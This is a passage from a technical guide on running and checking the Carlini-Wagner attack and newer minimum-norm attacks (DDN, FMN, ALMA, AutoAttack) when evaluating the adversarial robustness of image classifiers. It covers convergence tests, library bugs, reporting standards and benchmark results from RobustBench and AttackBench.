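Pintor and colleagues automate a similar check within a single run. They record the lowest loss reached so far at each iteration and compare the improvement over the last ten iterations with the improvement over the whole run. If the last ten account for 1% or more of the total, the attack was still making progress when it stopped. For the CW attack, the closest successful distance is a better quantity to track than the loss, because the loss changes with c. Ten iterations are also too few for a run of 10,000, so it makes sense to use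 the last tenth. For example, if the best distance falls from 0.90 to 0.50 during a search step and from 0.51 to 0.50 in its last tenth, the last tenth accounts for 0.01 of the 0.40 improvement, or 2.5%, and the search step needs more iterations.

The check would have shown that at least one published evaluation was unreliable. The original evaluation of an ensemble defence used ten steps of PGD. Pintor and colleagues' indicator showed that the attack had not converged on any of the 100 images. With 100 steps, accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

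In *Luring of Transferable Adversarial Perturbations in the Black-Box Paradigm*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2020) test a defence that places a second network in front of a classifier, so that adversarial examples made against the pair rarely fool the classifier alone. They used the CW attack to check that the extra network didn't simply change the distance an attacker needs. They ran 10 search steps of 500 iterations, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an initial c of 0.5, on 1,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets. They chose these settings because, according to the paper, more iterations did not lower the final distance.

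This one-sentence justification is far better than citing a library's defaults. Readers could check it if the paper also gave the distances at 250 or 1,000 iterations. It also covers only one learning rate. On their undefended CIFAR-10 network, Bernhard and colleagues found a mean distance of 0.42, nearly three times the 0.15 that Rony and colleagues found on another undefended network. The difference between the networks may explain the whole gap. But if the attack used Adam, as Carlini's code does, its first step at a learning rate of 0.1 would move a mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture by a distance of about 2.8. A search that keeps overshooting can stop improving while the distance is still too large, and running more iterations won't reveal the problem.

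The pilot should therefore include runs with the learning rate ten times lower and ten times higher, and runs with the first c changed in the same way. Carlini and colleagues also recommend starting at least once from random points near the image, and report that ten or more starting points work well. ART's CW attack has no setting for this. Adding noise to the images before passing them in doesn't help, because the attack would then minimise the distance to the noisy image.

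On MNIST, ART can also pass the convergence test because its distances have levelled off, even though the attack is still changing only the grey edges of the digits. ART's line search hardly moves black pixels, however long it runs. For pictures with large black or white areas, the evaluator should also attack the pilot images with Carlini's code or Foolbox and compare the distances.

### From the pilot to the full run

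Before the full run, the evaluator repeats the attack on 20 to 50 images with a batch size of 1 and compares the distances with those from the large batch. Differences in the third or fourth digit are harmless. If some distances are clearly smaller in one run than in the other, the images in the large batch are affecting one another, usually through early abort, an averaged loss or batch normalisation. Turning early abort off or correcting the loss is better than running everything one image at a time.

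The full run then uses the settings from the pilot on a sample chosen beforehand. It is worth saving the changed images as 32-bit numbers, loading them in a new session and classifying them again. If an image no longer fools the model, its success during the attack may have depended on its batch, the model's mode or a rounding difference.

If the evaluator has several runs, the right distance for each image is the shortest that any run found. Suppose two runs each break six of ten images, with four images in common. Each run alone leaves 40% accuracy, but together they break eight images and leave 20%. Averaging the two accuracies would give 40%.

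That kind of averaging was one of many faults in DeepSec, a platform built to compare attacks and defences under uniform conditions. Carlini (2019) rebutted it in detail in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*. DeepSec rated defences by their average result over all attacks, although a real attacker would use the one that works best. It also created its adversarial examples on undefended models and then ran them on the defended ones, while describing the test as having full access to the model.

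DeepSec also mistakenly calculated two attacks' success rates against an adversarially trained network from different numbers of images. It counted all 1,000 images for the second attack, but for the first it counted only the 134 that had already fooled the undefended network. This made the first attack look more than twice as strong, with a success rate of 39% compared with 16.3%. The first attack actually fooled the defended network with about 52 images, and the second with 163.

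### Signs that the attack is failing

The table lists four warning signs, the most likely cause of each and the test to run next.

| Sign | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Some accuracy remains with no bound | c never gets large enough, or the gradients are useless | attack an undefended model with the same settings |
| Success doesn't rise with the bound | faulty attack code, or failures hidden in the curve | look at the images that no run has broken |
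| Distances jump when c changes | too few iterations or too high a learning rate | run single search steps at several values of c |
| A one-step attack finds closer examples | a search that overshoots, or gradient masking | plot the objective against iterations for one image |

If both the defended and undefended models keep some accuracy with no bound on the distortion, the setup is at fault. The evaluator should check whether the attack is using probabilities instead of logits, raise the initial value of c, and add search steps. If only the defended model keeps some accuracy, the attack is probably getting stuck on it, and the next step is to try a different loss function or an attack adapted to the defence.

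Pintor and colleagues use this sign as one of their six tests, again on ten images. They applied it to six published robust models, using two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. Without a bound, the attack failed on two to five of the ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. They call these models' robustness evaluations unreliable. The result shows that the gradients misdirected the attacks on some images, but not that those images have adversarial examples within the L-infinity bound of 8/255. It is therefore a reason to try other attacks, but it doesn't give a corrected accuracy.

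An attack's success rate can't fall as the bound grows unless the attack is faulty, because a larger bound allows every change that a smaller one does. DeepSec reported such a fall on MNIST, where an attack was less successful at an L-infinity bound of 0.6 than at 0.2, even though a bound of 0.6 allows the attacker to turn every digit grey.

This can't happen with the accuracy curve from a single CW run, because the number of images with distances below the bound can't fall as the bound rises. The equivalent sign is a curve that falls at first and then stays flat above zero. If accuracy is 30% at an L2 distance of 2 and still 30% at 20, the attack has found no adversarial examples for the remaining 30% of images, and 30% may be far too high at the smaller bounds too.

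**Distances that jump with c.** ART doesn't return the c it used, but with `binary_search_steps` set to 1, it tries only `initial_const`. Five such runs on one image might give either of these patterns (the numbers are invented).

| c | Healthy search | Suspicious search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | failure | failure |
| 0.1 | failure | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | failure |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

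In the healthy search, the attack fails while c is too small and then succeeds at distances that grow slowly with c. In the suspicious one, the result depends mostly on where the optimizer was when its iterations ran out. A search over c can't work properly on this image, because it relies on failure meaning that c was too small. More iterations should restore the healthy pattern; if they don't, a lower learning rate may.

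If one-step FGM breaks an image within the bound and the CW attack doesn't, the CW distance for that image is too long. In the bone fracture test described earlier, FGSM also succeeded more often than the CW attack, though the two attacks measure distance differently.

Plotting the objective for one image and one value of c helps to separate the causes. The objective should mostly fall from one iteration to the next. A line that jumps up and down points to a high learning rate, while a line that is flat from the start means the gradient is close to zero. Carlini and colleagues also suggest a comparison with random noise, trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images, starting at a large distance and moving closer after every success. If random changes find closer adversarial examples than the CW attack does, the attack's gradients are unreliable.

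Pintor and colleagues found a fault in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks that can affect comparisons with the CW attack. The code returned the last image of the search even if that image no longer fooled the model and an earlier one had. On one defence with a very uneven loss, PGD had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images. A correct version of the CW attack doesn't have this problem because it keeps the closest adversarial example it finds.

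Comparing with published results can expose an error that all these tests miss. DeepSec's developers wrote their own versions of the attacks, and their FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images at an L-infinity bound of 0.3. Carlini wrote another version and reached 66% on the same model. DeepSec's PGD reached 82.4%, while earlier work had reported 100%. Carlini examined four of the attacks and found at least one serious flaw in each, although correct open-source versions already existed. An evaluator who writes or modifies a CW attack should therefore compare it with an established version on the same model and images before using it on anything new.

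None of these checks can prove a result is right. Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which find known kinds of bugs but don't show that a program has none. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item on it.

### Images that fail after rounding

Rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file can remove a small change. A change with an L2 distance of 0.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by 0.0018, which is less than half a level (half is 0.00196). Every value then rounds back to its original level.

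Real changes are less even, so rounding usually removes only part of them. The test is to round the returned images to the nearest level, classify them again and measure their distances again:

```python
x_file = (np.round(x_adv * 255) / 255).astype(np.float32)
```

Saving the images as ordinary PNG files has the same effect, so an evaluator who tests the saved images later may see a model recover some accuracy for no apparent reason.

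How to count images that fail after rounding depends on the threat model. If the evaluator is measuring the distance to the model's decision boundary, the continuous images count. If the attacker has to submit an image file, only the rounded images count, and the evaluator should try to repair the failures before recording them as robust. One way is to use Carlini and Wagner's greedy search. Another is to attack those images again with a slightly higher confidence κ, which pushes them further past the boundary, and keep whichever rounded image is closest to the original among those that still fool the model.

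A similar check applies to any part of a system that the attack didn't include, such as a detector or JPEG compression. Pintor and colleagues check whether an image fools the model under attack but not the complete system. When they tested a defence that compresses its inputs, DeepFool examples made without the compression step left the system with 74% accuracy, and in 78% of cases the image had fooled only the simplified model. An attack on the whole system reduced accuracy to about 1%.

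### What to report

Carlini and colleagues ask for every attack setting and for how the evaluator chose it. For the CW attack, a reader needs the following to judge a result or repeat it:

- **The code.** The name of the library, its exact version and any changes to it. "The CW attack" or "default settings" isn't enough, since both have changed between releases.
- **The settings.** Targeted or untargeted mode, and how the evaluator chose any target classes; confidence, learning rate, first c, search steps and iterations per search step; the rule for early abort; and, in ART, the limits on halvings and doublings. Values left at their defaults belong in the list too.
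- **The batch size**, with the result of the comparison at batch size 1.
- **The model and its inputs.** The weights, the pixel scale, any normalisation, and whether the distances refer to continuous or rounded images.
- **The sample.** How many images, how the evaluator chose them, whether they include images that the model already misclassified, and the model's accuracy on unchanged images.
- **Evidence of convergence.** The accuracy at the bound and the median distance for at least two iteration counts, the larger at least double the smaller.
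- **The distance curve.** Accuracy at every bound from zero to the point where it reaches zero, or the share of images that the attack never broke.

If the attack, the model or the choice of images involves chance, the report also needs a measure of the spread of the results. Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. DeepSec gave no error bars.

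Publishing the script, the model's weights and the distance for each image takes little work and lets readers answer most of the questions that a summary leaves open. They can calculate the accuracy at any other bound from the distances. Anyone who doubts the result can use the script and weights to rerun the attack with twice as many iterations and see whether the result holds.

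## Newer attacks to run beside it or instead

A careful CW run takes a lot of compute. The ART script above allows 20,000 gradient updates per image, not counting repeats with other learning rates or initial values of the trade-off constant c. Much of that compute goes to the search over c. Several attacks published since 2018 drop the constant or adjust it during the attack, and they usually need about 1,000 updates.

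### Finding small changes without a search over c

DDN ("decoupling direction and norm"), which Rony and colleagues introduced in 2018, controls the direction and the size of the change separately. With g for the gradient that leads towards misclassification and r for the size of the change, each iteration computes:

δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

r ← 0.95 r if the current image fools the model, otherwise 1.05 r

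x′ ← x + r · δ / ‖δ‖₂

In the linear example, the boundary is 0.5 away. DDN starts with r = 1, grows it once to 1.05 and then shrinks it, so its fifteenth iteration produces an adversarial example at 0.51. Carlini's code first succeeds in its fourth search step, after three full steps with c too small. On a real network the boundary curves, so DDN needs the remaining iterations to turn the perturbation towards the nearest part of the boundary.

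FMN ("fast minimum-norm"), from 2021, adjusts its bound on the perturbation's size at every iteration. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the remaining distance by dividing the logit gap by the length of the gradient. In the linear example, this gives the exact distance, 1/2 = 0.5, at the first iteration. After the first success, FMN tightens the bound when the current image is adversarial and loosens it when it isn't, by smaller and smaller amounts.

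ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack that Rony, Granger and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the most similar to the CW attack. Both balance misclassification against distance, but ALMA updates the weight between them during a single run.

The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from an image that the model already assigns to another class, such as a different picture from the dataset, and moves it towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary. It then follows the boundary to get as close to the original as it can. At each step, it treats the boundary as locally flat and computes the best move within a small radius, which is the only setting that needs tuning. Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most reliable near the boundary, so the attack should work better on models whose gradients are useless around the original image.

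Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* by attacking 1,000 images on each of six networks. They tuned every attack, trying up to 96 combinations of settings for CW. The table gives the median L2 distances for untargeted attacks.

| Network | CW | DDN | Brendel and Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
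| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet (64 × 64 pixels), logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Tuning didn't fix the CW attack's poor results on the first two networks. The first is an MNIST network from Madry and colleagues, and it has the same name and origin as the one that caused problems in earlier tests. On that earlier network, Rony and colleagues measured 67.3% accuracy at a bound of 1.5, even after combining CW, DDN and DeepFool. A median distance of 1.15 means that at most about half of the images are still classified correctly at that bound, so if the networks are the same, the combined figure was at least about 17 points too high.

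DDN isn't always the better choice. On the two ImageNet networks, the CW attack found clearly shorter distances than DDN in untargeted mode. In targeted mode, its distances were shorter on the ordinary network (0.44 against 0.64 for DDN) but longer on the other (0.70 against 0.58).

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack answers a narrower question, whether an adversarial example exists within one fixed bound. Croce and Hein designed it so that the evaluator has nothing to tune, and it runs four attacks:

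- **APGD with cross-entropy**, for 100 iterations. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size.
- **APGD with a targeted loss**, for 100 iterations against each of nine wrong classes.
- **FAB**, a minimum-norm attack, also for 100 iterations against each of nine classes.
- **Square Attack**, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 attempts.

Testing an image that resists all four attacks therefore requires 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 more model evaluations. Square Attack is included because masked gradients can cause the other three to fail at once.

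APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation bound. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. Users therefore don't have to choose a step size, which is the setting that most often spoils a PGD evaluation.

Its second loss fixes a weakness of the CW loss, its dependence on the scale of the logits. The untargeted form divides the gap between the logits of the correct class and the best wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, then negates the result. For logits of 5, 3 and 0 with the first class correct, that gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 10 leaves the result at −0.4, while the CW gap grows from 2 to 20. Croce and Hein found that the CW loss could leave an L-infinity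 result up to 21 points worse than the new loss. But the choice of loss made only a marginal difference for L2, so the new loss is a weak reason to abandon the CW attack in an L2 test.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten points. They present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

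RobustBench bases its rankings on AutoAttack, including the L2 ranking for CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.5. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, 2023) reported 84.86% robust accuracy at practically the same bound, 128/255, which was 4.44 points above the best earlier result. For L-infinity, the leading CIFAR-10 model in April 2026 had 73.71% robust accuracy, and the newest entries in RobustBench's table dated from 2024.

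### What AttackBench measured

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the attacks' original code. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 networks, using the whole test set of 10,000 images in batches of 128. On four ImageNet networks, they ran a smaller selection of implementations on 5,000 images.

Each attack had a budget of 2,000 passes through the model per image. Most attacks need a forward pass to compute the model's output and a backward pass to compute a gradient for each update, so they could make 1,000 updates. The attacks otherwise ran with their default settings. The main exception was CW, whose usual 10,000 iterations per search step would have far exceeded the budget. Cinà and colleagues shortened most versions so that the whole search over c fitted into the 2,000 passes, about 1% of the maximum in Carlini's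 code. The ranking therefore measures efficiency as well as strength.

The optimality score compares an attack's accuracy curve with the best curve available. For each image, AttackBench takes the shortest distance that any of the tested attacks found. Let ε₀ be the bound at which these distances bring accuracy to zero, ρ the accuracy on unchanged images, A the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the best curve. Then:

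optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the shortest known distances are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. An attack finds 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and fails on the last image. With ε₀ = 1, the area under each curve is the average distance, counting the failure as 1. The area is 0.65 for the attack and 0.55 for the best curve, so the optimality is (1 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.55), or 78%. The failure on the last image doesn't lower the score, because that image's best distance is ε₀. At a bound of 0.5, the attack and the best curve both give 50% accuracy. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a low optimality score how wrong the accuracy is at the bound they care about.

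A score of 100% means only that no other tested attack did better on any image. The true minimum distances remain unknown.

For L2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD tie for first at 92.9%, ahead of a targeted form of APGD (92.2%), the primal-dual attack PDGD (91.7%) and FMN (90.8%). On ImageNet, DDN leads with 98.6%. APGD searches for any successful perturbation within a bound, so AttackBench ran it up to ten times per image while narrowing the bound.

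The appendix to Cinà and colleagues' paper lists the CW attack separately for each library. The table gives the attack's optimality in per cent on the five CIFAR-10 networks, with DDN and APGD for comparison. AdvLib is a PyTorch library that Rony co-wrote. The last column is the plain average that AttackBench uses for its ranking.

| Attack and code | Ordinary | Provable defence | Confidence-calibrated | k-winners-take-all | Adversarially trained with generated data | Average |
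|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| CW, Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CW, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| CW, ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| CW, Torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD, original | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |

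With a hundredth of its usual running time, the CW attack from the first three libraries still came within about three points of DDN on the ordinary network and the network trained with generated data. It fell furthest behind DDN on the provable defence and on k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest internal values and makes gradients erratic.

An attack with a low average can still be the best one for a particular model. ALMA averaged only 76.0% because it did badly on two of the defences, but it scored 98.4% on the network trained with generated data, more than any other L2 attack. It also tied for first on the ordinary network, with 98.9%. ALMA is therefore worth considering alongside the overall winners when evaluating an adversarially trained model.

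According to AttackBench's website, coverage in August 2025 was still the same as in the paper.

### What the results show about the libraries

For the network trained with generated data, the ART version of CW failed on 38.8% of all images even though the attack had no distance limit, while the Foolbox version failed on none. An evaluator who used ART to measure accuracy without a distance limit would have reported 38.8% instead of the correct 0%.

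With its default settings, ART would probably have done even worse. It used about 1,520 backward passes per image in AttackBench, far more than its default 100 updates can use, so the benchmark must have allowed extra iterations. ART also used backward passes less efficiently, making about three for every forward pass, while the other four libraries made roughly one. Cinà and colleagues found that some CW code computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one.

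Torchattacks has the opposite error. It succeeded on every image on the ordinary network, but its optimality was only 65.3%, so its distances were too long. It stopped after about 200 of a possible 1,000 updates. Two likely causes are the rule that ends the attack for the whole batch when the total loss rises and the lack of a search over c.

Newer attacks have the same kind of trouble:

- **APGD.** For L1 distance, optimality fell from 90.9% with the original code to about 26% with ART. ART restarts the attack five times by default and the original runs it once, so ART used up its passes before it could try smaller bounds. Without a limit on passes, the restarts might have helped. For L2, ART's five scores average 71.5%, against 92.9% for the original.
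- **FMN.** Foolbox's L2 version averages 53.9% on CIFAR-10, against 90.8% for AdvLib's.
- **DDN.** AdvLib offers it with and apparently without rounding to whole pixel levels. On the confidence-calibrated network the first scored 82.4% and the second 98.0%. On the network trained with generated data they differed by only 0.3 points, presumably because rounding matters less when the distances are longer.
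- **Brendel and Bethge.** Foolbox's version averages only 30.9% for L2. On three of the five networks it made no backward pass at all, and its success rate hardly exceeded the share of images that the model misclassifies anyway. Cinà and colleagues report that the original code crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point, which may explain the result. Supplying the starting images by hand, as Brendel and colleagues did, should avoid the problem.

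Even an attack's original code can perform worse than another implementation. For L2 on ImageNet, APGD scored 36.2% with its original code, which used cross-entropy loss, and 95.9% with AdvLib, which used the scale-independent loss.

AttackBench may overrate weak implementations for two reasons. First, it saves the best adversarial example an attack finds along the way, even if the library would have returned a worse one, so a user of that library may get larger distances. Second, some optimality scores don't fit the formula. Torchattacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on the ordinary network, and its only successes were the 5.2% of images that the model already got wrong. The formula would give it an optimality of roughly zero, but the appendix lists 66.2%. ART's 58.0% on k-winners-take-all looks doubtful for the same reason, since the attack succeeded on barely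 more images than the model misclassifies without an attack. In such rows, the success rates are safer to rely on than the optimality scores.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise users to audit an implementation before relying on it. They still name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the few attacks that consistently beat the rest. Of these, only DDN and APGD matter for L2, since σ-zero is an L0 attack and PDPGD does best for L1 and L-infinity.

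### Whether to keep the CW attack

The best reason to run the CW attack today is to compare results with older papers. To show progress over a defence from 2018, a designer needs to run the same attack at the same settings on both models, which is possible only if the older paper names the library and the settings. The main result should still come from a modern attack.

A second reason to run CW beside newer attacks is that it searches differently. DDN follows the cross-entropy gradient with steps of controlled length, and AutoAttack's gradient attacks work within a perturbation bound or project onto an estimated decision boundary. CW combines the logit gap with Adam and the tanh change of variables. No attack in AttackBench reached 100% optimality, which means each missed some smaller perturbations that another attack found. A CW run can therefore still tighten a newer attack's result.

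CW also measures very small distances well when it has time to converge. It returns continuous pixel values, and in tests by Brendel and colleagues it beat DDN by a wide margin on an ordinary ImageNet network. This accuracy helps with undefended models, but at a bound of 0.5 both attacks would already have succeeded on most of the images.

The case against using CW as the only attack is stronger. A full run takes up to 90,000 updates, and the results of shorter runs depend heavily on the library, the initial c and the stopping rule. On some defended models, CW's median distance was still nearly three times the best one found, even after extensive tuning. DDN has fewer settings that matter, and running it for 1,000 iterations on every image can take less time than a single search step of Carlini's code.

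The sensible choice depends on what the evaluator needs:

| Purpose | Attack to start with | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at one L2 bound | AutoAttack | a long CW run on the images that survive |
| Distances or a full accuracy curve | DDN without rounding, or AdvLib's FMN | ALMA or CW, keeping the shortest distance per image |
| Comparison with an older CW result | CW with the older paper's code and settings | AutoAttack or DDN on both models |
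| A model with suspicious gradients | Square Attack and the Brendel and Bethge attack | an attack designed for the defence |

Running CW only on the images that the other attacks fail on keeps its compute manageable. A distance curve needs the same attacks run on every image, or it will be a tighter bound at some distances than at others.

### Why an adaptive attack is still necessary

RobustBench's own table shows the limits of a fixed set of attacks. Beside the accuracy under AutoAttack it lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has established, and for some defences the two differ:

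| CIFAR-10 defence, L-infinity | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, strongest version | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse would top the RobustBench table if AutoAttack alone decided the ranking. It is second because APGD is more effective against it once the attacker replaces the gradient of its special component with a usable approximation. For the neural ODE, the stronger attack generated adversarial examples on the network that the defence had started from and transferred them. Both changes required the attacker to know how the defence worked, not just to run AutoAttack for longer.

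For k-winners-take-all, one restart of APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack were enough to reduce robust accuracy to 7.40%. RobustBench also cites an adaptive evaluation that reduced a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

A newer general-purpose attack may add very little where the standard ones already work. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the 2024 attack MALT lowered one leading model's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, according to RobustBench, a difference of one image in 10,000. DAWA halved the accuracy of the dummy-class defence described earlier because it was designed for that kind of defence.

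These cases fit the warning from Tramèr and colleagues that a defence can stop any fixed attack without being robust. A designer can produce such a defence unintentionally, and repeated testing against the same attacks makes this more likely. The same paper's thirteen case studies show that even attacks labelled "adaptive" need scrutiny. An evaluator building a convincing adaptive attack identifies the part of the defence that stops the standard attacks and changes the loss, the gradient or the starting point to get around it. The CW objective remains a convenient base for such attacks, as it was against the detectors of 2017.
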